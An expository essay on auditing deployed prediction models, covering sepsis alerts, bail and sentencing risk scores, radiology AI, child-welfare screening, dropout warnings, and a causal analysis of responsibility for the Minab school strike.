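Two studies recorded how staff at five US hospitals responded to a different alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry et al., 2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order typically came 1.85 hours sooner than when nobody did.

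Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) then studied deaths among 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours. In August 2022, Halamka and Cerrato wrote that two recent studies suggested sepsis algorithms may be ready for "prime time".

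Patients who get a quick response may differ from the others in ways that affect their survival. Suppose a hospital has 600 sepsis patients with obvious symptoms, of whom 10% will die, and 400 with confusing symptoms and other illnesses, of whom 20% will die. Suppose also that a quick response doesn't change who dies. Staff respond quickly to 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones.

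| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick response | 480 | 160 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Slow response | 120 | 240 | 60 | 16.7% |

Quick responses appear to cut the death rate by 4.2 points, even though they save nobody. An analyst could correct this bias if the records showed which cases were confusing, and Adams and colleagues did adjust for recorded signs of severity. They could not adjust for what a doctor noticed at the bedside but didn't write down, or for how busy the ward was. Timing can also bias the comparison, since a patient who dies an hour after an alert may die before anyone can confirm it. But if staff hurry to the patients who look closest to death, quick responses will seem less useful than they are.

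Even a perfect comparison of quick and slow responses would not show what the alert itself achieved, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. To measure this, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly chose which patients' alerts staff would see at an emergency department in Cleveland. They used the first version of Epic's model and also notified a pharmacist. Patients whose alerts staff could see received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital.

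This was one trial of about 600 patients, but it supports Epic's point about workflows. A model with many false alarms may still help if a pharmacist is ready to act on the real ones. Liu and colleagues mention that mortality fell after another alert system was introduced, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could explain the drop. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the second version of Epic's model reduces deaths.

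### When a model causes the harm it predicts

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's accuracy can hold up after deployment, or even improve, because the model is harming patients. A hospital that monitors accuracy might therefore wrongly assume that the model is safe.

In one example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to keep it for patients who are likely to live longest. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

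The paper gives no figures for this example, so suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 of whom would survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them would survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | Treated, 60 survive | Treated, 60 survive |
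| Fast-growing tumours | Treated, 40 survive | Untreated, 20 survive |
| Share of survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Share of deaths with fast-growing tumours | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Because the model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of the two percentages above it. The new policy kills 20 people, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the centre has widened the difference between them.

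Conversely, a model's measured performance can fall because its use helped patients. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. A clinic uses a model to identify the high-risk group and gives them a drug that halves their heart attacks to 20. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and a manager who looks only at AUC might withdraw the model even though its use prevented 20 heart attacks.

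The meaning of a change in AUC therefore depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the combinations for a simple case.

| Who gets treatment with the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
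| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies only when there are two groups of patients, the old policy treated all patients alike, and the mix of patients stays the same. The researchers offer it for reviewing a model that a hospital has already deployed without proper testing, not as a substitute for a trial.

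Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would reveal a change at the cancer centre, where the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% now do. But the heart-attack model also loses its calibration, because it predicted 40% and the drug brought the rate down to 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only for people on whom the treatment had no effect.

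The researchers' simulations show that predictions can be harmful in this way even without unusually strong treatment effects, but nobody knows how common such predictions are in hospitals. Some doctors do use predictions as in the example. One score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. The score does no harm if that treatment really is futile for them. However, guidance from US and European medicines regulators concentrates on monitoring predictive performance, which can't show whether the treatment is futile.

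Van Amsterdam and colleagues also suggest that a beneficial alert could lower its own measured accuracy, and they suggest reconsidering the 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model for this reason. If staff treat flagged patients early enough to prevent sepsis, correct warnings will look like false alarms. This can't explain the false alarms in Boston, where staff never saw the alerts.

### What doctors need a model to predict

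In the 1990s, researchers trained a neural network on records from hospitals around Pittsburgh to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The network predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for others. This pattern was in the records because doctors treated asthma patients so aggressively that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the predictions to allocate beds would have taken away the care that kept those patients alive.

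Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that medical models commonly predict something other than what doctors need to know. A doctor deciding on treatment wants to know how patients would fare if they all received the same care, but a model trained on records predicts how they fared under the different care they actually received. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, compared with 5% of those with asthma, who get intensive care. If 20% of the patients with asthma would die without intensive care, a model that predicts 5% for them matches the records but is dangerously wrong for deciding who needs an intensive care bed.

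Collecting better data doesn't solve this, and Tal argues that it tends to make the problem worse, because the model learns the effects of existing care more precisely. Making the model easier to interpret can help someone notice the error, but it doesn't correct the prediction. The selective labels problem also affects diagnoses, because records show a disease only in patients whom doctors tested. This limits how much the repair to the care-management algorithm helps, since a model that predicts recorded illnesses may still underestimate how sick people are if they rarely see a doctor.

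Recorded outcomes are good enough for some purposes. A hospital manager who wants to know how many beds pneumonia patients will need next month needs a prediction of what will happen under current care. Problems arise when someone uses the same prediction to change that care.

Tal recommends judging a model's accuracy against the prediction the doctor needs, using knowledge of causes to work out what the records would have shown if patients had received equal care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also favour models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. Such models need either large randomised trials or records that include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

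The cancer centre needed four survival rates, one for each type of tumour with and without radiotherapy. Its records contained only the two rates with radiotherapy, because it had treated everybody. Another ten years of the same records would have made the 60% and 40% estimates more precise, but would not have shown that only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive untreated. To learn that before changing its policy, the centre needed results from patients who went without radiotherapy, ideally from a randomised trial.

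## How much do people change what the model recommends?

Randomised trials can measure how staff respond to a prediction, as well as how a treatment affects patients. In the Cleveland trial of sepsis alerts, staff saw alerts for only a randomly chosen group of patients, so any systematic difference in care between those patients and the others came from showing staff the alerts.

### Showing the output at random

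*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses this design to compare people alone, people who see a model's recommendation, and the model alone. For example, a court might hear 2,000 bail cases and show the judges a risk score in half of them. The main obstacle to the comparison is selective labels.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released and came to court | 560 | 590 |
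| Released and failed to appear | 140 | 130 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 300 | 280 |

With the score, the judges made 10 fewer mistaken releases. Nobody knows how many of the detained defendants would have come to court. But because the court assigned the cases at random, about the same number of defendants in each column, N, would have come if the judges had released everyone. The judges needlessly detained N − 560 people without the score and N − 590 with it, which is 30 fewer whatever N is. So the score prevented 40 mistakes, even though the total in each column is unknown.

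If a needless detention is more or less serious than a mistaken release, the court can weight it:

change in harm = (F₁ − F₀) + ℓ × (T₀ − T₁)

F is the number of released people who failed to appear, and T is the number who came to court. The subscript is 1 when judges see the score and 0 when they don't. The ratio ℓ is the harm of a needless detention divided by the harm of a mistaken release.

No court let the model decide alone, so an auditor can only put upper and lower bounds on its performance. Cases where the judge and the model agree cancel out of the comparison, because both are right or both are wrong. When they disagree, the outcome is known if the judge released the person. If the judge detained someone the model would have released, the auditor has to calculate the result twice, first assuming that all such people would have behaved, then assuming that none would have.

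The design also assumes that seeing the score in some cases doesn't affect how a judge decides the others. A judge who learns from the scores that older defendants rarely reoffend may remember this when the score is hidden, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations to study how researchers' method of assigning cases can change the estimated effect on judges.

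### Bail decisions in Dane County

Those simulations start from a real experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, a common American tool that scores an arrested person's risk of failing to appear in court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release without a deposit. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The percentages below come from their counts.

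| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| No cash bail, though the tool recommended it | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail, though the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

In each row, the percentages in the second and third lines are shares of the cases with that recommendation. Judges agreed with the tool in 76% of cases when they saw its recommendation and in 70% when they didn't. If the county had recorded only the first figure, judges would have seemed to rely on the tool more heavily than they did. The recommendation made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

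The tool didn't make the decisions significantly more accurate either. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect, but it found suggestive evidence that the tool made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for high-risk men. An average would hide these differences.

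Following the tool's recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. Without seeing the recommendations, the judge released 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and set cash bail for 89 for whom it recommended release. If 10 of the 195 committed a new violent crime, which is about the average rate of 5%, the judge was right in at least 185 of these 284 disagreements. The tool could have been right in at most 99, which assumes that none of the 89 would have committed a violent crime if released.

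This comparison has two weaknesses. First, violent crime is so rare that a judge who released everybody would probably have made fewer mistakes than either the real judge or the tool. Second, the harshness may not be model error, because the formula that produces the recommendation also reflects how much risk a county will tolerate. If the formula is too strict, the county can loosen it without changing the scores.

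Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and had it decide each case. Llama 3 would also have set needless cash bail more often than the judge. Much stronger models have been released since then. The model also decided alone, so the test doesn't show how a judge would respond to a language model's advice.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores for some offenders in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. Nobody randomised who saw the scores, so *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders just below the cut-off with offenders just above it, who had almost the same score but a different recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely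 to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges responded to the recommendations, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

To see whether introducing the scores changed sentencing overall, the researchers compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change. Among nonviolent offenders, judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two effects cancelled out. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

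One reason is that judges were lenient with young people. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young offenders had high scores. If judges had followed every recommendation, young offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders', and their sentences would have grown by 53% relative to older offenders'. The actual relative increases were 4 percentage points and 12%.

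Whether the judges were undermining the scheme depends on its purpose. If its only aim was to prevent crime, they were ignoring useful information. But courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less, and a judge can believe a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is wrong for him. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have mistaken such choices for bad predictions. This is a reasonable warning, but such choices can't explain all the mistakes in the New York bail data, where at least a fifth of the judges failed Rambachan and Ludwig's test even when it allowed them to apply different standards by race and age.

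The scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide, but the disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. One cause was that Black defendants had higher scores on average. The other was that judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score, and a better model would not correct that.

In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that if judges had strictly followed the tool, incarceration would have fallen but sentences for young people would have increased. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this and other research on judges and conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Liu and colleagues report a larger change in New Jersey, where pretrial detention fell by 67% after the state adopted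 a risk tool, but they warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms.

### Relying on a model too much or too little

Over-reliance, which researchers often call automation bias, means following a model when other available information shows that it is wrong. A doctor might act on a false alarm, or miss an illness because no alarm sounded. Under-reliance, often called algorithm aversion, means giving too little weight to a model that is right. An auditor can't measure under-reliance by counting overrides, because overriding a model that is wrong is not under-reliance.

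*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it found no clot and 84% of those where it found one. They rejected 30% of the clots it detected in the first year and fewer later. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they would rise in both cases.

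In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked in four setups, in random order: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The researchers judged accuracy by how closely the answers matched the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

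The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve it. The radiologists moved their answers towards the AI's predictions, and they did better when those predictions were very confident and worse when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. A simplified version of the model they use for the first mistake is

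new odds = old odds × Lʷ

where L is how strongly the AI's prediction favours disease and w is the weight the radiologist gives it. The correct weight is 1. A radiologist with a lower w under-relies on the AI, and one with a higher w over-relies on it.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4 if it were independent evidence, but she gives it only half weight, so she doubles the odds and arrives at 33%. If the prediction was based on something she had missed, she should have gone up to 50%. But if it was based mostly on the same shadow, it adds little and should perhaps multiply the odds by only 1.5, which gives 27%. In that case her estimate is too high, even though she gave the prediction only half weight.

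Telling her to trust the AI more would help in the first case but do harm in the second. Agarwal and colleagues show that if giving the AI too little weight were people's only mistake, its help would always improve their accuracy. Their accuracy can fall when they treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people give AI advice too little weight, both in its own experiment and in the radiologists' data.

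Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that a hospital would do best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the prediction with their own judgment correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who does see it. The AI in this experiment was a 2019 image classifier, so the result is better evidence of how people use predictions than of how well current systems read X-rays.

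### When the scores were wrong in Allegheny County

Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of another report. It shows a score from 1 to 20 for the whole family. If any child's foster-care score is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

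The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros for information that was in the records, so some families' scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They had 12,680 reports from before the tool was introduced and 10,946 from after, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

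Staff did respond to the tool. The share of reports they investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that met the supervisor rule and fell from 61% to 49% among all others. But when the tool showed too low a score for a family, staff were more likely to investigate than when a family with the same true score had it shown correctly. These investigations also led to services or a reopened case more often, which suggests that staff had noticed real risks. They could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, and many had done the job before the tool existed.

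However, the fault wasn't random and may have affected riskier families more. Many of the wrong scores were also only slightly wrong, so staff who followed them would often have made the right decision. There was some evidence of over-reliance, but it is weak because it comes from only 41 families to whom the supervisor rule applied by mistake. Staff seemed more likely to investigate these families, and fewer of those investigations led to services.

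Fogliato and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the highest-scoring families automatically, keeping the total number of investigations the same.

| Share of reports investigated | Black children | Other children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Highest scores, no staff decision | 66% | 51% | 15 |

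Staff reduced the disparity by 6 points compared with the algorithm alone, but this only returned it to its level before the tool. An official who said that human judgement made the system fairer and a critic who said that the system was no fairer than before could both be right, because they would be using different baselines. The gap between children in poorer neighbourhoods and others did narrow, from 5 points before the tool to 1 point when staff used it. It would have been 11 points with the algorithm alone.

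Staff responded to scores in much the same way for both racial groups, and they also used other information. The smaller racial gap didn't come from staff overriding high scores more often for Black families. Because of selective labels, a smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better.

### One score for a whole household

*The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's study of a later version of the tool, argues that the developers treated several policy decisions in its design as technical ones. The developers had called one threshold, used to decide which facts about families went into the model, "rather arbitrary".

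One of these choices was to give a household the score of its highest-scoring child. The ACLU describes a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The family is reported over concerns about the 5-year-old, but the county's rules would put the whole family in the "high-risk" group. Larger families have more chances to reach the cut-off of 18. If each child had a 10% chance of reaching it and siblings' scores were unrelated, 10% of one-child families would be high-risk, compared with 27% of three-child families.

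Under the household rule, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households were classified as high-risk. Predicting each child's risk more accurately would not remove the effect of combining the predictions for a household. The ACLU also objects to using criminal justice and mental health records, which cover some communities more heavily than others, and facts about families' pasts that they can never change.

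One reason to look at the whole household is that a child nobody mentioned on the telephone may be the one in danger. Before it had the tool, the county required staff to assess every child on a report. That policy doesn't require a single score for the household, though, and the county could show staff each child's score separately. The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published its findings.

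### Predictions without follow-up

Since 2012, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System has predicted which pupils in grades 5 to 8 will fail to graduate from high school on time, and schools can look up the results online. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analyzes nearly a decade of data on over 200,000 pupils. The predictions were reasonably good. Of the pupils rated low-risk, 97% graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk.

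To measure the warnings' effect, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-offs between risk groups. A higher-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the real effect could have been zero. The result was similar in the schools that used the system actively. This comparison can't rule out larger benefits for pupils far above the cut-off.

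About two-thirds of schools logged on regularly, so the warnings reached many of them. But the state only recommended that schools help high-risk pupils first, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools lacked the guidance and money to turn a warning into useful help. According to Liu and colleagues, the state kept no systematic record of what schools did. An auditor therefore can't tell whether schools did nothing or tried things that didn't work.

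The researchers question whether individual predictions were necessary. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and the state could use information about schools and districts alone to identify a group of pupils just as suitable for help. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools would also be easier to act on. A state can give a struggling school more teachers, whereas a counsellor with a list of high-risk 13-year-olds may have little to offer them.

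Predictions can help when combined with follow-up. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising programme that used students' data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the predictions and the advising together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain.

Caseworkers may ignore even predictions of what would help each person. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot from 2009 in which researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that estimated which employment programme would benefit each jobseeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Suppose the recommended programme would raise a jobseeker's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points, but the tool changes the caseworker's choice for only 5% of jobseekers. The employment rate then rises by only half a percentage point, which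 a trial could easily miss. A null result shows that giving caseworkers the tool achieved little, but the recommendations may still have been good.

### When a change to the model backfires

Developers often remove race or sex from a model to make its predictions more equal. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that this can make the final decisions less equal if the person using the predictions has mistaken beliefs about the groups.

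Suppose an admissions officer believes that men average 70 on a mathematics test and women 60, when the true averages are 64 and 66. A model that doesn't use sex predicts 65 for everyone. This matches the overall average she expects, so she sees no reason to change her mind and still rates men 10 points higher. A model that uses sex predicts 64 for men and 66 for women. If she gives equal weight to the model and to her own beliefs, she rates men at 67 and women at 63. Removing sex from the model therefore widens the gap in her ratings from 4 points to 10, even though it removes the 2-point gap in the model's predictions.

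Gillis and colleagues asked people to estimate others' mathematics scores and gave them average scores for similar test-takers. When the averages combined men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although women had actually done better. When men and women had separate averages, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. Participants seem to have misunderstood how age and education related to women's scores; rating women below men of the same age and education was not the main cause of the gap. These results are preliminary and come from a laboratory task. An organisation may also have legal reasons to leave sex out of a model.

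Virginia introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders that could only authorise longer sentences. An auditor who read only the rules would have predicted that average sentences would rise, but they fell. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political blame if someone they treated leniently committed another crime.

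### Does human review make a tool low-risk?

US federal agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments, staff training and a way for people to appeal. A White House budget office memorandum from April 2025 applies this label when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, has decided that several of its tools aren't high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that tools of their kind are. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), the department's reason is that its staff don't rely fully on the output when they act.

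Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that people can't review an output without being influenced by it. This is too strong as a general claim. The caseworkers in the 2009 pilot largely ignored their tool, and the Dane County recommendations raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. But Virginia's judges gave noticeably different sentences to people with nearly identical risks, and a rule requiring a supervisor's approval preceded a large shift in whom Allegheny County investigated. We therefore can't tell how much a tool influences an agency's decisions just from knowing that a person reviews its output.

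The main issue with the department's surveillance towers near the border is case selection, which happens before any human review, rather than influence on the reviewer. The towers detect people, vehicles and animals and send alerts to agents. The department says a tower is not high-impact because it "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect", but Froude points out that the alerts determine where agents go. An agent who checks each alert can dismiss a false one, but will never review a person the tower missed. And if the agent has to drive out and question someone to find out that an alert was false, dismissing it comes too late to prevent the encounter.

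The same limit applies to the British benefit reviews. An agency that wants to rely on human review as a safeguard could hide the output in a random share of cases and measure how often decisions change. That would work for a tool that helps an agent decide about a person already at the desk, but usually not for a tower, because without the alert no agent would go to look.

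## When does the separation break down?

Bail decisions, tax audits and sepsis alerts happen thousands of times, so an auditor can compare rates and estimate how much model error and choices about where AI is used each contribute to a harm. After a single accident, there is only one outcome to study, and usually several things went wrong. A dispute over a missile strike in Iran shows how hard it can then be to tell whether a model, its operator or the people using it caused the harm.

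### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, and pictures from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school. The available evidence suggests that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United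 States at fault.

The US government has not published an official explanation. A general from outside Central Command, which runs the war, reportedly submitted findings in April. In July, Democratic senators called for their release within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still secret when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November. Almost everything below about why the strike happened therefore comes from unnamed officials, former officers and reporters' reconstructions.

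### Competing accounts of the cause

Critics blamed AI in the days after the strike, but officials and former officers then blamed people. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike. A week later, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the early speculation about AI was wrong, citing former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the base had probably been on a list the military had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed the changes in the satellite pictures, though an internet search would have turned up the school.

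An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, makes the opposite claim, attributing the strike to a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", the language model made by Anthropic. But the OECD labels this text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's view. It also classes the event as a "hazard", its term for a harm that could plausibly happen but hasn't, even though the entry reports at least 165 deaths. The reasons given for this classification concern Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, not the strike. The entry is very weak evidence about the Minab strike, but someone counting AI accidents from such a database could easily include it.

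Later reporting suggests that at least one analyst had seen what Albergotti's sources said analysts had missed. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The software that held the note had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

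In July, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, writes that they did it for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the warnings were built into the platform the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder says it remains unclear whether anyone requested target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence.

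Bloomberg published the fullest account in September. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relates that account, in which officials familiar with the investigation described a chain of failures: old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had sharply scaled back its office for protecting civilians, and those cuts may also have contributed.

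The outdated record is the best-supported of these causes, because nearly every account includes it and the satellite pictures are consistent with it. The claim about bypassed warnings comes from a few unnamed sources, but it is specific, and the platform's logs could probably confirm or refute it. AI's role is the least clear. The military used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence feeds and helps staff plan strikes, and Claude worked inside it. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Maven may have given priority to a site that people had put on the list years earlier, but no account cited here describes what the software did with this building.

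Even with full records, an auditor would struggle to assign the outdated entry to one source of error, because three explanations can be true at once. If Maven recommended the site, its output was wrong about the building, which looks like model error. Running the system on a database with known gaps was a deployment choice. And if staff could have checked a current picture and didn't, human follow-up also failed.

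### Causes that add up to more than 100%

Lawyers often begin with the but-for test, under which something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the strike needed both a wrong record and a missing check. Let R be 1 if the database lists the school as a military building and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if nobody checks the entry properly and 0 if somebody does. Then

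strike on the school = R × C

If the record is wrong and the check is missing, the strike goes ahead. Fixing either one would prevent it, so each accounts for 100% of the harm, for a total of 200%. If the strike also required commanders to ignore a warning, the total would be 300%.

This arithmetic is correct because each percentage measures how much of the harm one repair would have prevented, and different repairs can prevent all of the same harm. Neither the agency that kept the database nor the commanders who skipped a check can reduce their share by pointing to the other's failure. Shapley averaging would give each of them half, so the shares would total 100%, but it might suggest that a correct record would have prevented only half of the harm.

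Whether the missing check was a but-for cause depends on what "check" means. Albergotti points out that reviewers who didn't compare new pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. If an officer had only reopened the same record and confirmed that it said "naval facility", the strike would have gone ahead. A comparison with current pictures would probably have stopped it, since they showed a playground and sports markings. An auditor who thinks a proper check would have caught the mistake 70% of the time could say that the missing check had a 70% chance of being a but-for cause. The wrong record would still certainly be a but-for cause, as long as nothing else would have put the school on the list.

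The test also shows that a system can cause harm without making a mistake. If US forces would have struck the site that morning with or without Maven, Maven was not a but-for cause. But suppose that without Maven, planners could have prepared only 200 targets for the first day instead of 1,000, and would have left Minab until somebody had time to look at it again. Then Maven was a but-for cause even if it processed every record correctly. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed, which is compatible with both possibilities.

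Omissions are also difficult to handle because there are so many of them. An automatic comparison with a public map might have caught the error, and so might a phone call, a second satellite pass or a congressional inquiry in 2020. Each missing safeguard is a but-for cause if it would have worked. To keep the list to a sensible length, an auditor has to decide which safeguards somebody had a duty to provide, which the causal test can't determine. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch bases this duty on the laws of war, which require an attacker to take all feasible precautions, and rejects the idea that the strike was a blameless mistake.

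### Degrees of responsibility

The but-for test breaks down when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose two separate databases both list the school as a base, and an entry in either is enough to put it on the target list. Correcting one database would not prevent the strike, because the other would still list the school. Neither error passes the but-for test, so the total falls from 200% to zero, even though the two wrong records caused the strike.

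Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that handles both situations. It starts by asking how many other things would have to be different before the outcome depended on the factor in question. If k is the smallest such number, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Anything that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. With two redundant databases, an auditor has to imagine correcting one before the error in the other makes a difference, so k is 1 and each error has a responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any remaining supporter's vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1.

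The table compares the measure with the other two methods, using invented review procedures. In the last two rows, three officers review a target and the strike needs two approvals.

| What went wrong | But-for cause? | Shapley share of each | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record and missing check, both needed | Yes, both | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two wrong records, either one enough | No, neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
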